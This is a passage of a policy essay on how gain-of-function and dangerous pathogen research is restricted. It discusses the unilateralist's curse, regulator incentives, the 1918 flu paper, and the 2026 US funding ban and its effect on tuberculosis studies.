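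Supporters also fear that outside control will deter useful work. The ethicist David Resnik has argued that scientists may avoid a project if a government could censor the results, even if it never does. Advice without legal force can have the same effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* points out that researchers who ignored the NSABB could lose funding. Uncertainty about what is allowed deters researchers, so a clear law might deter fewer of them than a vague norm.

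### Five problems with forbidding science

In *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argue against legal bans. They say law is too imprecise for fast-moving research, hard to enforce across borders, unpredictable in its effects, slow to change and open to improper political influence. They prefer codes of conduct, limits on publication and voluntary standards that scientists develop themselves.

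American controls on dangerous pathogens, for example, are imprecise. They rely partly on a list of "select agents", the organisms and toxins that terrorists are thought most likely to use. In 2017 scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Critics complained that the work would help others make smallpox, but horsepox was not on the list. The NSABB had warned in 2010 that lists of organisms were a poor basis for regulation and that it would be better to regulate genetic sequences by what they do. A law could avoid this problem by describing the danger in general terms and requiring researchers to consult a regulator before they start. This would cover more new dangers than a list, but it would leave more researchers unsure whether the law applied to them.

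Enforcing limits across borders is harder, since a banned experiment may happen in another country. Fauci and Gerberding, who each headed a US health agency, said in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005) that a worldwide ban on research on that virus would be impossible to enforce. They were probably right, but voluntary rules have the same weakness. The 2012 pause on bird flu research bound only the 39 people who had signed it. Scientists do have one advantage over national governments, because they can appeal directly to colleagues in other countries, as they did in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

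Marchant and Pope's point about unpredictable effects is strongest against closing a whole field. Critics have said that secrecy around nuclear research held back civilian nuclear power because only people working on national security and firms that could afford clearance got the information. A ban on one experiment is less likely to do this kind of damage. The harm from an unregulated experiment is also hard to predict, so uncertainty alone does not favour either side.

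Legislatures are slow. Americans who want to challenge a federal agency's conduct in court depend largely on two statutes that Congress passed in 1946, before most of the government's big research programmes existed (NASA, for example, dates from 1958). The legal scholar Eric Johnson argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that neither statute was designed for government laboratories whose accidents could kill millions, and that Congress has never filled the gap. Slow legislatures can also leave a mistaken ban in force. One remedy is an expiry date, so that a ban ends unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

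The worry about political influence is also justified. In 2003, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on past temperatures and on the human causes of climate change. But expert committees are subject to political influence too. The NIH, which paid for the ferret experiments, also coordinates the NSABB and can influence who sits on it. In 2014 it dismissed the board's remaining original members as concern about laboratory accidents was growing.

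The problems Marchant and Pope describe are good reasons to keep bans narrow and temporary, and to let specialists apply them. They are weaker reasons to prefer voluntary rules, because those can also be vague, apply only within national borders and serve the interests of the people who write them.

### Why scientists may misjudge the danger

Scientists know more than officials about how an altered virus behaves in a ferret, but they may know less about who would want to steal it. Evans and colleagues point out that some of the relevant information is classified. Scientists also need publications to advance their careers, and journals profit from important papers, but most of the people who could catch an escaped virus get neither benefit.

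In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton decided on behalf of a whole city to risk a nuclear accident. Enrico Fermi's team, which he supervised, was about to start the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. Compton knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster, but he chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, who was a lawyer. Compton later explained that Hutchins could only have refused, and "this answer would have been wrong. So I assumed the responsibility myself."

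The reactor ran safely, so Compton was right about the physics. But physics could not determine how much risk the people of Chicago should bear, and he kept the decision from the one person who might have refused on their behalf. The war required secrecy, which gave him a better excuse than most researchers have.

Medicine offers more evidence that good intentions are not enough. After the trials of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code required researchers to get their subjects' consent, but abuses continued, including in the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. In *On Genies and Bottles*, the philosopher David Koepsell (2009) argues that systematic protection came only with laws and review committees. He thinks most of the researchers responsible were thoughtless rather than malicious. When he wrote, these committees protected people who took part in experiments, but research did not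 need a regulator's approval just because it might endanger everyone else. Outsiders arguably need more protection than research subjects, because nobody asks for their consent.

### The 1918 flu paper

In 2005 *Science* had to decide whether to publish a paper on reconstructing the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The journal consulted the directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the government's Office of Biotechnology Activities. All three thought the benefits of publication far outweighed the security risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the last minute Michael Leavitt, the US health secretary, insisted that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity review the paper too. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that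 late concerns from the government nearly stopped publication.

The board voted unanimously for publication. But Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote in the editorial *Better Never Than Late* (2005) that he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise". He relied on a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of fundamental research should be freely published unless the government classifies them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* notes that this leaves no option between full publication and classification, such as removing the dangerous details, unless export controls apply. Officials could hardly classify work that scientists had done openly, and editors have almost always published such papers in full.

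Kennedy had good reasons to resist. Senior officials had already approved the paper, and an advisory board whose advice an editor must always follow is a censor. But the officials were not fully independent, because government scientists, including some at the CDC, had done the reconstruction. His statement also applied to a vote whose reasons he had not yet seen. If the board had learned from secret intelligence that a terrorist group was waiting for the paper, its members might not have been free to tell him why they objected.

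The board approved the paper, so nobody knows what Kennedy would have done after a unanimous vote against it. But a society that wants the board to be able to stop a publication needs a law that gives that power to the board or someone it advises, because it cannot rely on every editor to agree.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving decisions to scientists also creates a statistical problem, even if they are all careful and unselfish. Suppose ten laboratories could each do an experiment that is in fact too dangerous. Each judges it independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The experiment stays undone only if all ten get it right, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

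1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

With twenty laboratories the chance is 64%. The laboratory that proceeds is the one that made the most optimistic mistake, and nobody in this example has broken a rule or acted out of ambition.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. It arises when each of several parties can act alone for what it believes to be the common good. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who expected little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

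The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each party's chance of wrongly approving the act and *N* is the number of parties. It assumes the parties make mistakes independently. Virologists read the same papers and train in the same laboratories, so they will often be wrong together. If all ten laboratories always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 5%. The true figure in this example is probably between 5% and 40%.

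Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid the curse. The parties can share their evidence and try to agree. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, just as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. In their model, each of two parties should act only if its estimate of the benefit is more than about half the typical error in such estimates, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds the full typical error. The third way is to "comply in action, defy in thought", as they put it, with each party keeping its own opinion but letting the group decide.

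In the example above, requiring at least six of the ten laboratories to vote for the experiment would cut the chance of their wrongly allowing it from 40% to about three in a million. This also assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently, so a vote gives no such protection if they share the same blind spot.

### When the group is wrong

Requiring agreement can also suppress good research. Suppose an experiment is worth doing, and each of ten laboratories has a 60% chance of realising this. If they act alone, at least one will almost certainly do it. If at least six must agree, the vote will stop it 37% of the time. Individual vetoes are worse still. If each of ten reviewers has a veto and a 5% chance of seeing a danger that is not there, together they will block 40% of the worthwhile experiments they review. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this as the same curse in reverse,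 so adding committees does not always improve decisions.

They also admit that independent-minded people have often done good by defying everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields. Scientists who break with the majority already risk their funding and promotion. According to the post, where caution is needed, people can argue about the specific harm without appealing to the curse.

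Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm, but they mainly argue that the right amount of deference depends on what else discourages people from acting alone. Scholars who feared the Church probably needed less deference. Today's scientists win prizes for being original and first, so the unilateralist's curse may be a greater danger now. The forum post is right that specific arguments about harm are better, but experts may still disagree after hearing them all, as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's paper.

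Their principle therefore applies only when several parties could each act, or block an action, for the common good. These parties should follow existing laws or customs if everyone obeying them would remove the unilateralist's curse, the bias towards acting alone. Otherwise they should hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they cannot hold a vote, they should act only if they think a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues consider this a strong starting presumption, but it is decisive only where the bias is greater than the pressures against it.

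It is not obvious who should vote on an experiment. People who think it is a bad idea may never build the laboratory it requires, so a vote among only those able to run it would favour approval. For example, asking only the virologists who make pathogens more transmissible would be a poor test of whether they should do so. Bostrom and colleagues mention giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, but do not settle the question.

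*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that researchers need extra caution where nothing later will catch a mistake, which is most likely with new technologies, weak regulation or a small chance of enormous harm. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, by contrast, should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong gives gain-of-function research on flu as an example of work that needed more caution. He says the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and that these checks had been designed for ordinary risks.

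### Limits on the regulator

Giving a government agency the final say over research, instead of scientists, creates other dangers. Evans and colleagues reject both complete autonomy for scientists and letting a regulator ban research whenever it thinks the expected harms exceed the benefits. Such a regulator will tend to be too cautious, because the public will blame it if it allows an experiment that causes an epidemic, but few people will credit it if it allows one that leads to a vaccine years later.

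Researchers would also find officials' decisions hard to predict, and might avoid harmless projects for fear of a ban. A presumption in favour of freedom, such as Stich's margin *t*, does not solve this if officials can choose a different margin each time. Evans and colleagues therefore take three safeguards from the theory of free speech.

Under the separation of powers, courts can protect speech from governments partly because judges do not have to win the next election. A body that rules on dangerous research should likewise be independent of politicians and of agencies with a stake in its decisions, and its staff should have no reason to exaggerate the danger. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) does not meet this standard because the government can dismiss its members.

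Another safeguard is to require stronger reasons for more intrusive restrictions. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts are less demanding about rules that only control when, where or how people speak. Similarly, a regulator should need a stronger case to suppress a finding than to stop paying for a project. The botulinum researchers' delay was a mild restriction because it would last only until an antitoxin was available. The NSABB's first recommendation on bird flu would have removed details from the papers indefinitely.

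The last safeguard limits what counts as a danger. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon (1972) asked why a government might ban instructions for making bombs at home but should not ban revolutionary writings, although both could lead to violence. He answered that free and equal citizens could accept the first ban, but not the second, without giving up their right to judge political ideas for themselves. On this view, a government may restrict data that would help someone start a pandemic, but it may not restrict climate research just because the results would embarrass it.

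Scanlon's test is good at ruling out political pretexts, but it would not have settled whether the bird flu papers would help anyone cause a pandemic. A regulator still needs good evidence and sound judgement to decide that.

### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Johnson has the opposite worry, that government agencies will not be cautious enough. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different situations. An agency that regulates other people's work gets blamed for accidents and gets little credit for discoveries. If an agency runs its own experiments, it gets credit for the discoveries and could lose money and prestige if its work were found too dangerous.

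Johnson compares the standards agencies apply to others with those they apply to themselves. US regulators often act when a private activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. In 2000 a Department of Energy laboratory started a particle accelerator that critics feared could produce a type of matter capable of destroying the Earth. One risk model showed only that the chance of making a dangerous particle was no more than 1 in 10,000, and a report for the laboratory called this "a comfortable margin of error". This upper limit was later lowered to 1 in 100,000, and the physicists also argued on other grounds that the machine was safe. But a regulator would be unlikely to accept such a margin from a private company.

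He blames this partly on moral hazard, people's tendency to take bigger risks when others bear much of the harm. His example is the astronaut Mike Mullane, who was supposed to sit by the space shuttle's escape hatch during the return to Earth so he could open it in an emergency. Mullane stayed on the upper deck instead to enjoy the view. He risked his crewmates' lives as well as his own, and they got nothing out of it.

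Scientists in an agency may also keep quiet about dangers to protect their careers. In 1957 the head of physics at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote that the lab must not let anyone use its accelerator if their personality might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were. A researcher there could reasonably have hesitated to raise a far-fetched but terrible risk.

Johnson proposes letting courts review an agency's experiments if they could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe. At present, American judges mostly check procedure. In 1997, opponents of NASA's Cassini mission sued because the spacecraft carried plutonium. The court found that NASA had considered the risks as the law required, and said it could not second-guess the agency's expertise. Johnson thinks judges could do more without being physicists, because they can recognise a safety assessment that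 was rushed or written by someone with an interest in the result.

Johnson's argument about the conflict of interest is persuasive, but his case studies are of accidents that did not happen, so they cannot show how often agencies misjudge. Courts would make mistakes too, and an opponent could use a lawsuit to delay harmless research. Limiting lawsuits to irreversible catastrophes, as Johnson proposes, would keep out most such suits if judges insisted on a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen.

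His cases concern experiments that agencies run themselves, but a similar conflict arises when they pay others to do the work. The NIH chose to fund the ferret experiments, so a finding that they should never have happened would have reflected badly on it. The agency can supply expert evidence about such research, but someone else should make the final decision.

### Comparing the ways to enforce a limit

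Governments that want more than voluntary restraint can require independent review, license laboratories or experiments, make laboratories insure against the harm they cause, or attach conditions to research funding. The table compares how these measures would typically work, though the details depend on the law.

| Method | Who decides? | Who can appeal? | Does it cover private money? | Does it reach work abroad? |
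|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | A board with no stake in the project | Whoever the law names | Only if review is compulsory | Only if a funder or employer insists on it |
| Licensing | A regulator | The applicant, and sometimes people at risk | Yes | No |
| Liability insurance | Insurers beforehand, courts after an accident | Laboratories can try another insurer, and victims can sue | Yes, if compulsory | Only if the other country requires it |
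| Funding conditions | The funder | Usually only the applicant, within the agency | No | Yes, if the same funder pays |

Independent review deals best with the conflict of interest that worries Johnson. It also helps with the unilateralist's curse, because one board applies the same standard to every laboratory. But an editor like Kennedy can ignore a board that can only advise, so for the most dangerous work, a licence or grant should require the board's approval.

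Licensing can also reduce the number of laboratories able to make a dangerous mistake. In 2014 the molecular biologist Richard Ebright recommended to Congress that the United States cut its high-containment laboratories from about 1,500 to between 25 and 50. Evans and colleagues suggest confining the riskiest gain-of-function work to a few sites, or even one. In the earlier example, allowing two laboratories instead of ten to consider the experiment would cut the chance of a wrong decision to proceed from 40% to about 10%. However, the few licensed laboratories would face less competition, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to check their claims.

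Who can appeal affects how cautious a licensing system is. Erasmus could go to court over its export licence. But if only the researcher can appeal, courts may correct an overcautious decision while leaving a reckless one in place. Neighbours and public health authorities should therefore be able to challenge an approval too. A short deadline and a requirement to present evidence of serious danger would make it harder for them to appeal just to cause delay.

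Compulsory insurance is attractive because it would make laboratories pay for the risks they impose, and an insurer might insist on better training or equipment. It could work well for ordinary accidents, such as an infected employee, but it would fail for a pandemic. If a laboratory owed $1 million for each of 20 million deaths, the lowest toll in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, the bill would be $20 trillion, which no insurer could pay. A fair premium would be $2 billion a year at their lowest probability of a pandemic and about $600 at Fouchier's. An insurer would therefore have to settle the same scientific dispute as a regulator, and any cap on what it had to pay would leave the worst outcomes uninsured.

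The threat of a lawsuit does little more to deter such risks. Johnson points out that a laboratory could not compensate for millions of deaths. Survivors might also be unable to prove where the virus came from. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe therefore has to take effect before the experiment begins.

Funding conditions are the easiest of these to introduce, since an agency can change its terms without a new law. They don't cover privately funded work, which Evans and colleagues expect to make up a growing share of dual-use research. But unlike licences, they can apply abroad. The NIH was paying for the experiments in Rotterdam, so it could have attached conditions to them, even though American regulators had no general power over a Dutch laboratory.

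Licences and funding conditions work best together, because a licence covers private work at home and a funding condition covers work the government supports abroad. Neither covers a researcher who uses private money in a country with no such rules. Evans and colleagues argue that a restriction can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, because a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe may save many lives. That is usually right, but a virus that escapes abroad can still reach the country that banned the experiment. If the work moves to a laboratory with worse containment, the ban could make an accident more likely, so governments should try to agree on common minimum standards before imposing bans that would push the work abroad.

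## How are dangerous pathogen experiments restricted now?

The United States restricts dangerous pathogen research mainly through conditions on federal funding. On 20 July 2026, the White House approved a policy that forbids federal agencies to fund experiments that could do serious harm by changing a pathogen in any of seven ways. Under earlier policies, the government had paused this kind of work or reviewed it more strictly, but researchers could still hope to get funding eventually.

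### From a pause to a ban

The U.S. government meant its October 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research to be temporary. In a statement that appeared in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, NIH said it had funded such experiments partly because they helped show which viruses might cause a pandemic. NIH promised to observe the pause while the government consulted its biosecurity board and the National Research Council.

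Under a review system introduced in 2017, an advisory panel examined funding requests for experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, and projects that passed could get federal money. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022) reported that some experts, including Marc Lipsitch, wanted stricter rules. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), virologists said that reviews were slow and opaque, and that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. It was also hard to tell which experiments needed a review. Gillum and Vogel (2022) saw the dispute over Boston University's hybrid coronavirus as a sign that agencies and universities were struggling to interpret federal guidance.

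In May 2024 the US government published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It gave research on extinct pathogens the closest scrutiny and paid more attention to dangers to plants and animals, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times. Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he and his co-authors also objected that the policy covered only research funded by the US government. They still considered its rules the clearest in the world for this kind of science.

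On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to start, President Donald Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed work that the 2024 policy would have covered. In June, according to a University of Maine summary, NIH announced that it would end support for such research in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 and came more than ten months late.

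### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. An experiment meets the first if it seeks or achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving, at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the harm that an organism causes worse, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting useful immunity to the organism, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
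3. making it resistant to a useful treatment or preventive measure, in medicine or farming, or helping it to evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct organism

The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, but sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars lost. Examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until they cannot function properly, and a loss of trade in an important farm product. Smaller effects in several areas can together meet the condition. An "information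 hazard" also counts, so dangerous knowledge might meet the condition even if nothing escaped.

Both conditions must hold. The first is so broad that the second has to exclude a great deal of ordinary biology. The policy covers any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm any living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Adapting a virus to grow in hens' eggs, a traditional step in making flu vaccine, arguably changes which species it infects. That work would fall outside the ban only because nobody expects it to cause a disaster.

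The government describes this as a move from lists of pathogens to an assessment of risk. The new approach should cover an organism like horsepox, which was not on the American list when scientists synthesized it, but researchers lose the certainty that a list provides.

Some experiments clearly fall under the ban. The 2011 ferret experiments were meant to make a deadly flu virus spread through the air between mammals, which is the fourth outcome, and a pandemic would easily satisfy the second condition. The seventh outcome covers recreating the 1918 flu virus, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Science*, pointed out. Government scientists recreated it for the paper *Science* published in 2005.

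It is less clear whether a large enough benefit can make an experiment permissible. A footnote to the definition says that some research will contribute to drugs and vaccines, and that readers should weigh this against the possible harm. But the policy begins by stating that there are "clear cases" in which the benefits do not outweigh the risks and the research should never happen. A researcher could read the footnote as an exception for valuable work, or as a reminder that the government has already weighed the benefits against the risks.

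The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, such as China, or by listed foreign institutions and individuals. The ban applies whether or not the project involves a pathogen. For work in other countries, the funding agency must check that local oversight meets American standards.

### How a proposal gets through

Before applying for NIH money, a virologist must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research, which is ineligible, or "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The potential category covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences for society. She confirms her answer in writing, and an official at her university certifies that the application is truthful.

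If the researcher thinks her project may fall into either category, she and a university committee compare its risks and benefits before she submits it. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents but does not require them to. If the agency is interested in the project, she and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become the banned kind.

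The agency checks the researcher's statement on every proposal it is considering and looks for risky projects that researchers and universities have missed. It sends projects in the potential category to a single review board for the whole government, which the policy calls an independent third-party review body. The board should reply within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if the research is urgent for national security or a declared emergency. Its members must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise should include microbiology, ethics and law enforcement.

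The new board improves on the old arrangement because it will apply one standard to every agency's projects. But funding agencies keep more control than NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, suggested when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that they would no longer assess their own work. They set up the board, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. The agency that wants to fund the work still makes the decision. The policy gives no right of appeal to researchers whose projects fail review or to neighbours who think the board has been reckless.

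The board also has a narrower job than the 2017 panel, which could judge that a dangerous experiment was worth doing. The new board reviews projects to make sure they are not dangerous gain-of-function research. If it decides that an experiment meets that definition, no safety measures can make the experiment eligible. Most arguments about whether an experiment is worth the risk will therefore become arguments about whether it meets the definition.

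After the researcher gets the grant, her university committee reviews the project at least once a year if it was board-approved. If her work unexpectedly begins to look like the banned kind, she must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. This rule addresses a problem in the bird flu case, where, according to one account, the Rotterdam group was surprised that its virus became airborne.

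A researcher who fails to "recognize and report" such a result can lose her current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The maximum penalty is the same whether she made a mistake or deliberately lied about a project, although agencies may choose a lighter one. They may also treat a researcher's violation as her university's, so her colleagues could lose their funding too. Grant agreements must make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone defrauds it.

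To catch false statements, the board may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year, in which researchers say their projects belong in neither category. If it audited the full 25%, someone who made one false statement a year would have a 76% chance of facing an audit within five years. The real share could be much smaller, because 25% is a maximum and every life-science proposal that comes close to funding needs a statement. Even an audit may not help much if the auditors see only what the researcher chose to write down.

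### A tuberculosis study

The hard cases are ordinary studies that resemble something on the list. Suppose a microbiologist wants to learn how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a common antibiotic so that doctors can detect resistance sooner and chemists can design a better drug. Resistant strains already exist in patients, but new ones would also arise during her study.

The third outcome seems to apply, because bacteria that the drug used to kill would become resistant to it. The definition makes no exception for changes that also occur in nature, so it wouldn't help her to object that the same thing happens in patients all the time.

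So her case depends on whether her work "could" have serious consequences for society. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and other drugs would probably still work against her strains, so an escape would be unlikely to overwhelm hospitals. Yet a strain that turned out to resist several drugs could cause an outbreak that was expensive and difficult to treat. Under the policy, an outcome counts if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it technically possible and highly unlikely. Her study looks acceptable by that standard. But the standard defines the phrase "has the potential", which appears in neither category's definition. One definition uses "could", and the other uses both "could" and "could potentially". Officials probably want the standard to apply to both categories, but she would risk her funding by relying on that.

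She might play safe by classifying the study as potentially dangerous. The board would then face the same question, and she would need a risk mitigation plan to ensure that no banned research took place. If creating a resistant strain is banned, she could comply only by dropping the part of the study that answers her research question. The policy is also inconsistent about these plans. It allows potentially dangerous research to go ahead after a review, but its definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using one to allow that research.

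A rough calculation suggests what she will do. A review takes about 3 months, and the longest funding ban lasts 60. If officials caught every mistake and always imposed the maximum, a 5% chance that they would disagree with her would make a negative statement as costly as a review:

0.05 × 60 months = 3 months

If they caught only a quarter of mistakes, the break-even point would be 20%. She would therefore often be wise to ask for a review even if she thought the study was probably fine, so the board could receive a large number of harmless projects. She could also avoid the problem by studying something else.

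### The projects suspended in 2025

NIH had already applied very similar wording to tuberculosis research. By July 2025 it had suspended more than 40 awards under Trump's order. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, found from press reports and its own review that at least 22 of these were for tuberculosis research. Officials had flagged 12 of those 22 under the clause about drug resistance. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards that NIH might suspend. A year later *Science* reported, in Huxiu's translation, that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

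According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies were meant to find genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some were designed to weaken it. The group is not neutral about tuberculosis funding, but The Washington Post reported that some of NIH's own reviewers had considered nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies safe, and that Memoli overrode them to include those studies. If NIH's experts and its deputy director could not agree on which experiments the wording covered, a careful applicant may not be able to tell either.

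The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) protested to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, writing that some of the halted experiments had been standard practice in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years without harm. That record is good evidence that routine methods are safe, but it does not rule out that a new strain could be more dangerous than its predecessors.

Delaying research can also do harm. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. If the suspensions delayed by one year a treatment that would have prevented 0.1% of those deaths, about 1,300 more people would die. Nobody knows whether any of the suspended projects would have led to such a treatment, or whether any would have caused the harm that the suspensions were meant to prevent. Because tuberculosis spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, the case for stopping routine research on it looks weak.

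Other suspensions puzzled scientists even more. According to Huxiu, some of the projects studied antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to fight deadly viruses, and did not work directly with a pathogen.

### What the policy leaves out

The policy is a condition of funding and does not make any experiment a crime. A company that takes no federal money can make a flu virus more transmissible without violating it, though other laws, such as those on listed pathogens, still apply. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures and warns that refusing may affect their chances of federal money later. This warning gives a company a reason to comply only if it hopes for a government contract.

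Universities that do receive federal life-science money must assess all their biological research, including privately funded projects, and report any in either category to their main funding agency once a year. In the 2022 Boston case, the university argued that it had paid for the hybrid coronavirus experiment itself. Today it would have to assess that experiment and report it if it fell into either category, but the policy would not clearly require it to stop, and an annual report might reach the agency after the experiment was over. The policy also does not specify which strain to compare a modified virus with, which was the other point in dispute in that case.

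According to a footnote, stopping all of this research in the United States would take new legislation. Bills were already before Congress in 2025, but the ones GAO (the government's audit office) described also dealt with federal funding. One would have denied federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function experiments. Two others would have created an independent board with the power to approve or refuse federal funding, which the new board cannot do.

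Purely computational research is exempt too, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. If scientists use software to design a new microbe, the policy applies only when their proposal includes a plan to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

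Another exemption is badly worded. The policy leaves scientists free to develop "essential medical products and medical countermeasures to protect against bioterrorism" or biological weapons. If the words from "to protect" onward apply only to countermeasures, all essential medicines are exempt. If they also apply to medical products, a drug for ordinary tuberculosis may not qualify.

The policy does little to restrict publication. It says journals "could consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly, and it requires authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. The government now applies the main restriction before the money is spent and the organism exists, which it did not do in 2011.

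### The government's reasons and its critics

HHS, the US health department, defended the policy by saying that advances in science "must never come at the expense of" the public's safety or the nation's security. The policy targets research that could have serious effects on society, so it is more moderate than this statement, which taken literally would forbid any research with the slightest risk to outsiders. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, emphasised that dangerous gain-of-function research could endanger American lives and that the government had never explicitly prohibited it before. He also called on scientists to consider the risks and benefits of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk categories.

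The government also claims, on its web page about the policy, that several "complex and subjective" policies have become "a single, clear standard", and that this will help to restore public trust in research. Having one standard makes it easier to know where to look. Critics, including some who had wanted tougher rules, disagree with the government mainly about whether the standard is clear.

Lipsitch, who had given cautious support to the 2025 order, told *Science* that the ways officials might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy's wording allows both. A permissive agency could decide that few experiments really threaten society, or give great weight to a possible vaccine, while a cautious one could treat every resistant bacterium as the start of an epidemic.

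Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government means to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. According to Huxiu, she also objects that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. This is a good argument against punishing researchers for unexpected results, but a weaker one against requiring them to stop and report those results. Her claim about the government's motives is harder to establish. According to the U.S. Government web page, the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research, but the tuberculosis suspensions make the worry about a chilling effect more credible, whatever officials intended.

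ASM (2026) supports strong oversight in principle, but mainly objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the difference between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research is "ambiguous as written". These problems make each other worse, because researchers who misread an unclear definition could face a severe penalty.

Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards making the rest of the world meet American standards (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In the United States, he would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and better training. That would reduce accidents in the experiments that continue, but it would not stop someone from misusing the results, and even an excellent laboratory can have an accident with a virus that could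 start a pandemic. The government has a much stronger case for refusing to fund the few experiments that create such viruses than for refusing to fund studies like those on tuberculosis.

### Waiting for the details

How strict the policy is depends heavily on the instructions each agency writes for its researchers. The policy gives two deadlines for these instructions, 180 days in its introduction and 120 days in its implementation section. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice to researchers, uses the shorter deadline, which fell in mid-November if the count began when the White House approved the policy. The review board was due in October, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees.

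NIH will keep the flagged projects on hold until both its instructions and the review board are ready. In September 2026, its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the NIH requirements as forthcoming. In early December, it was still unclear whether the agencies had met their deadlines or who would sit on the board. A tuberculosis project that NIH suspended in July 2025 and had not released by then would have been on hold for about 17 months.

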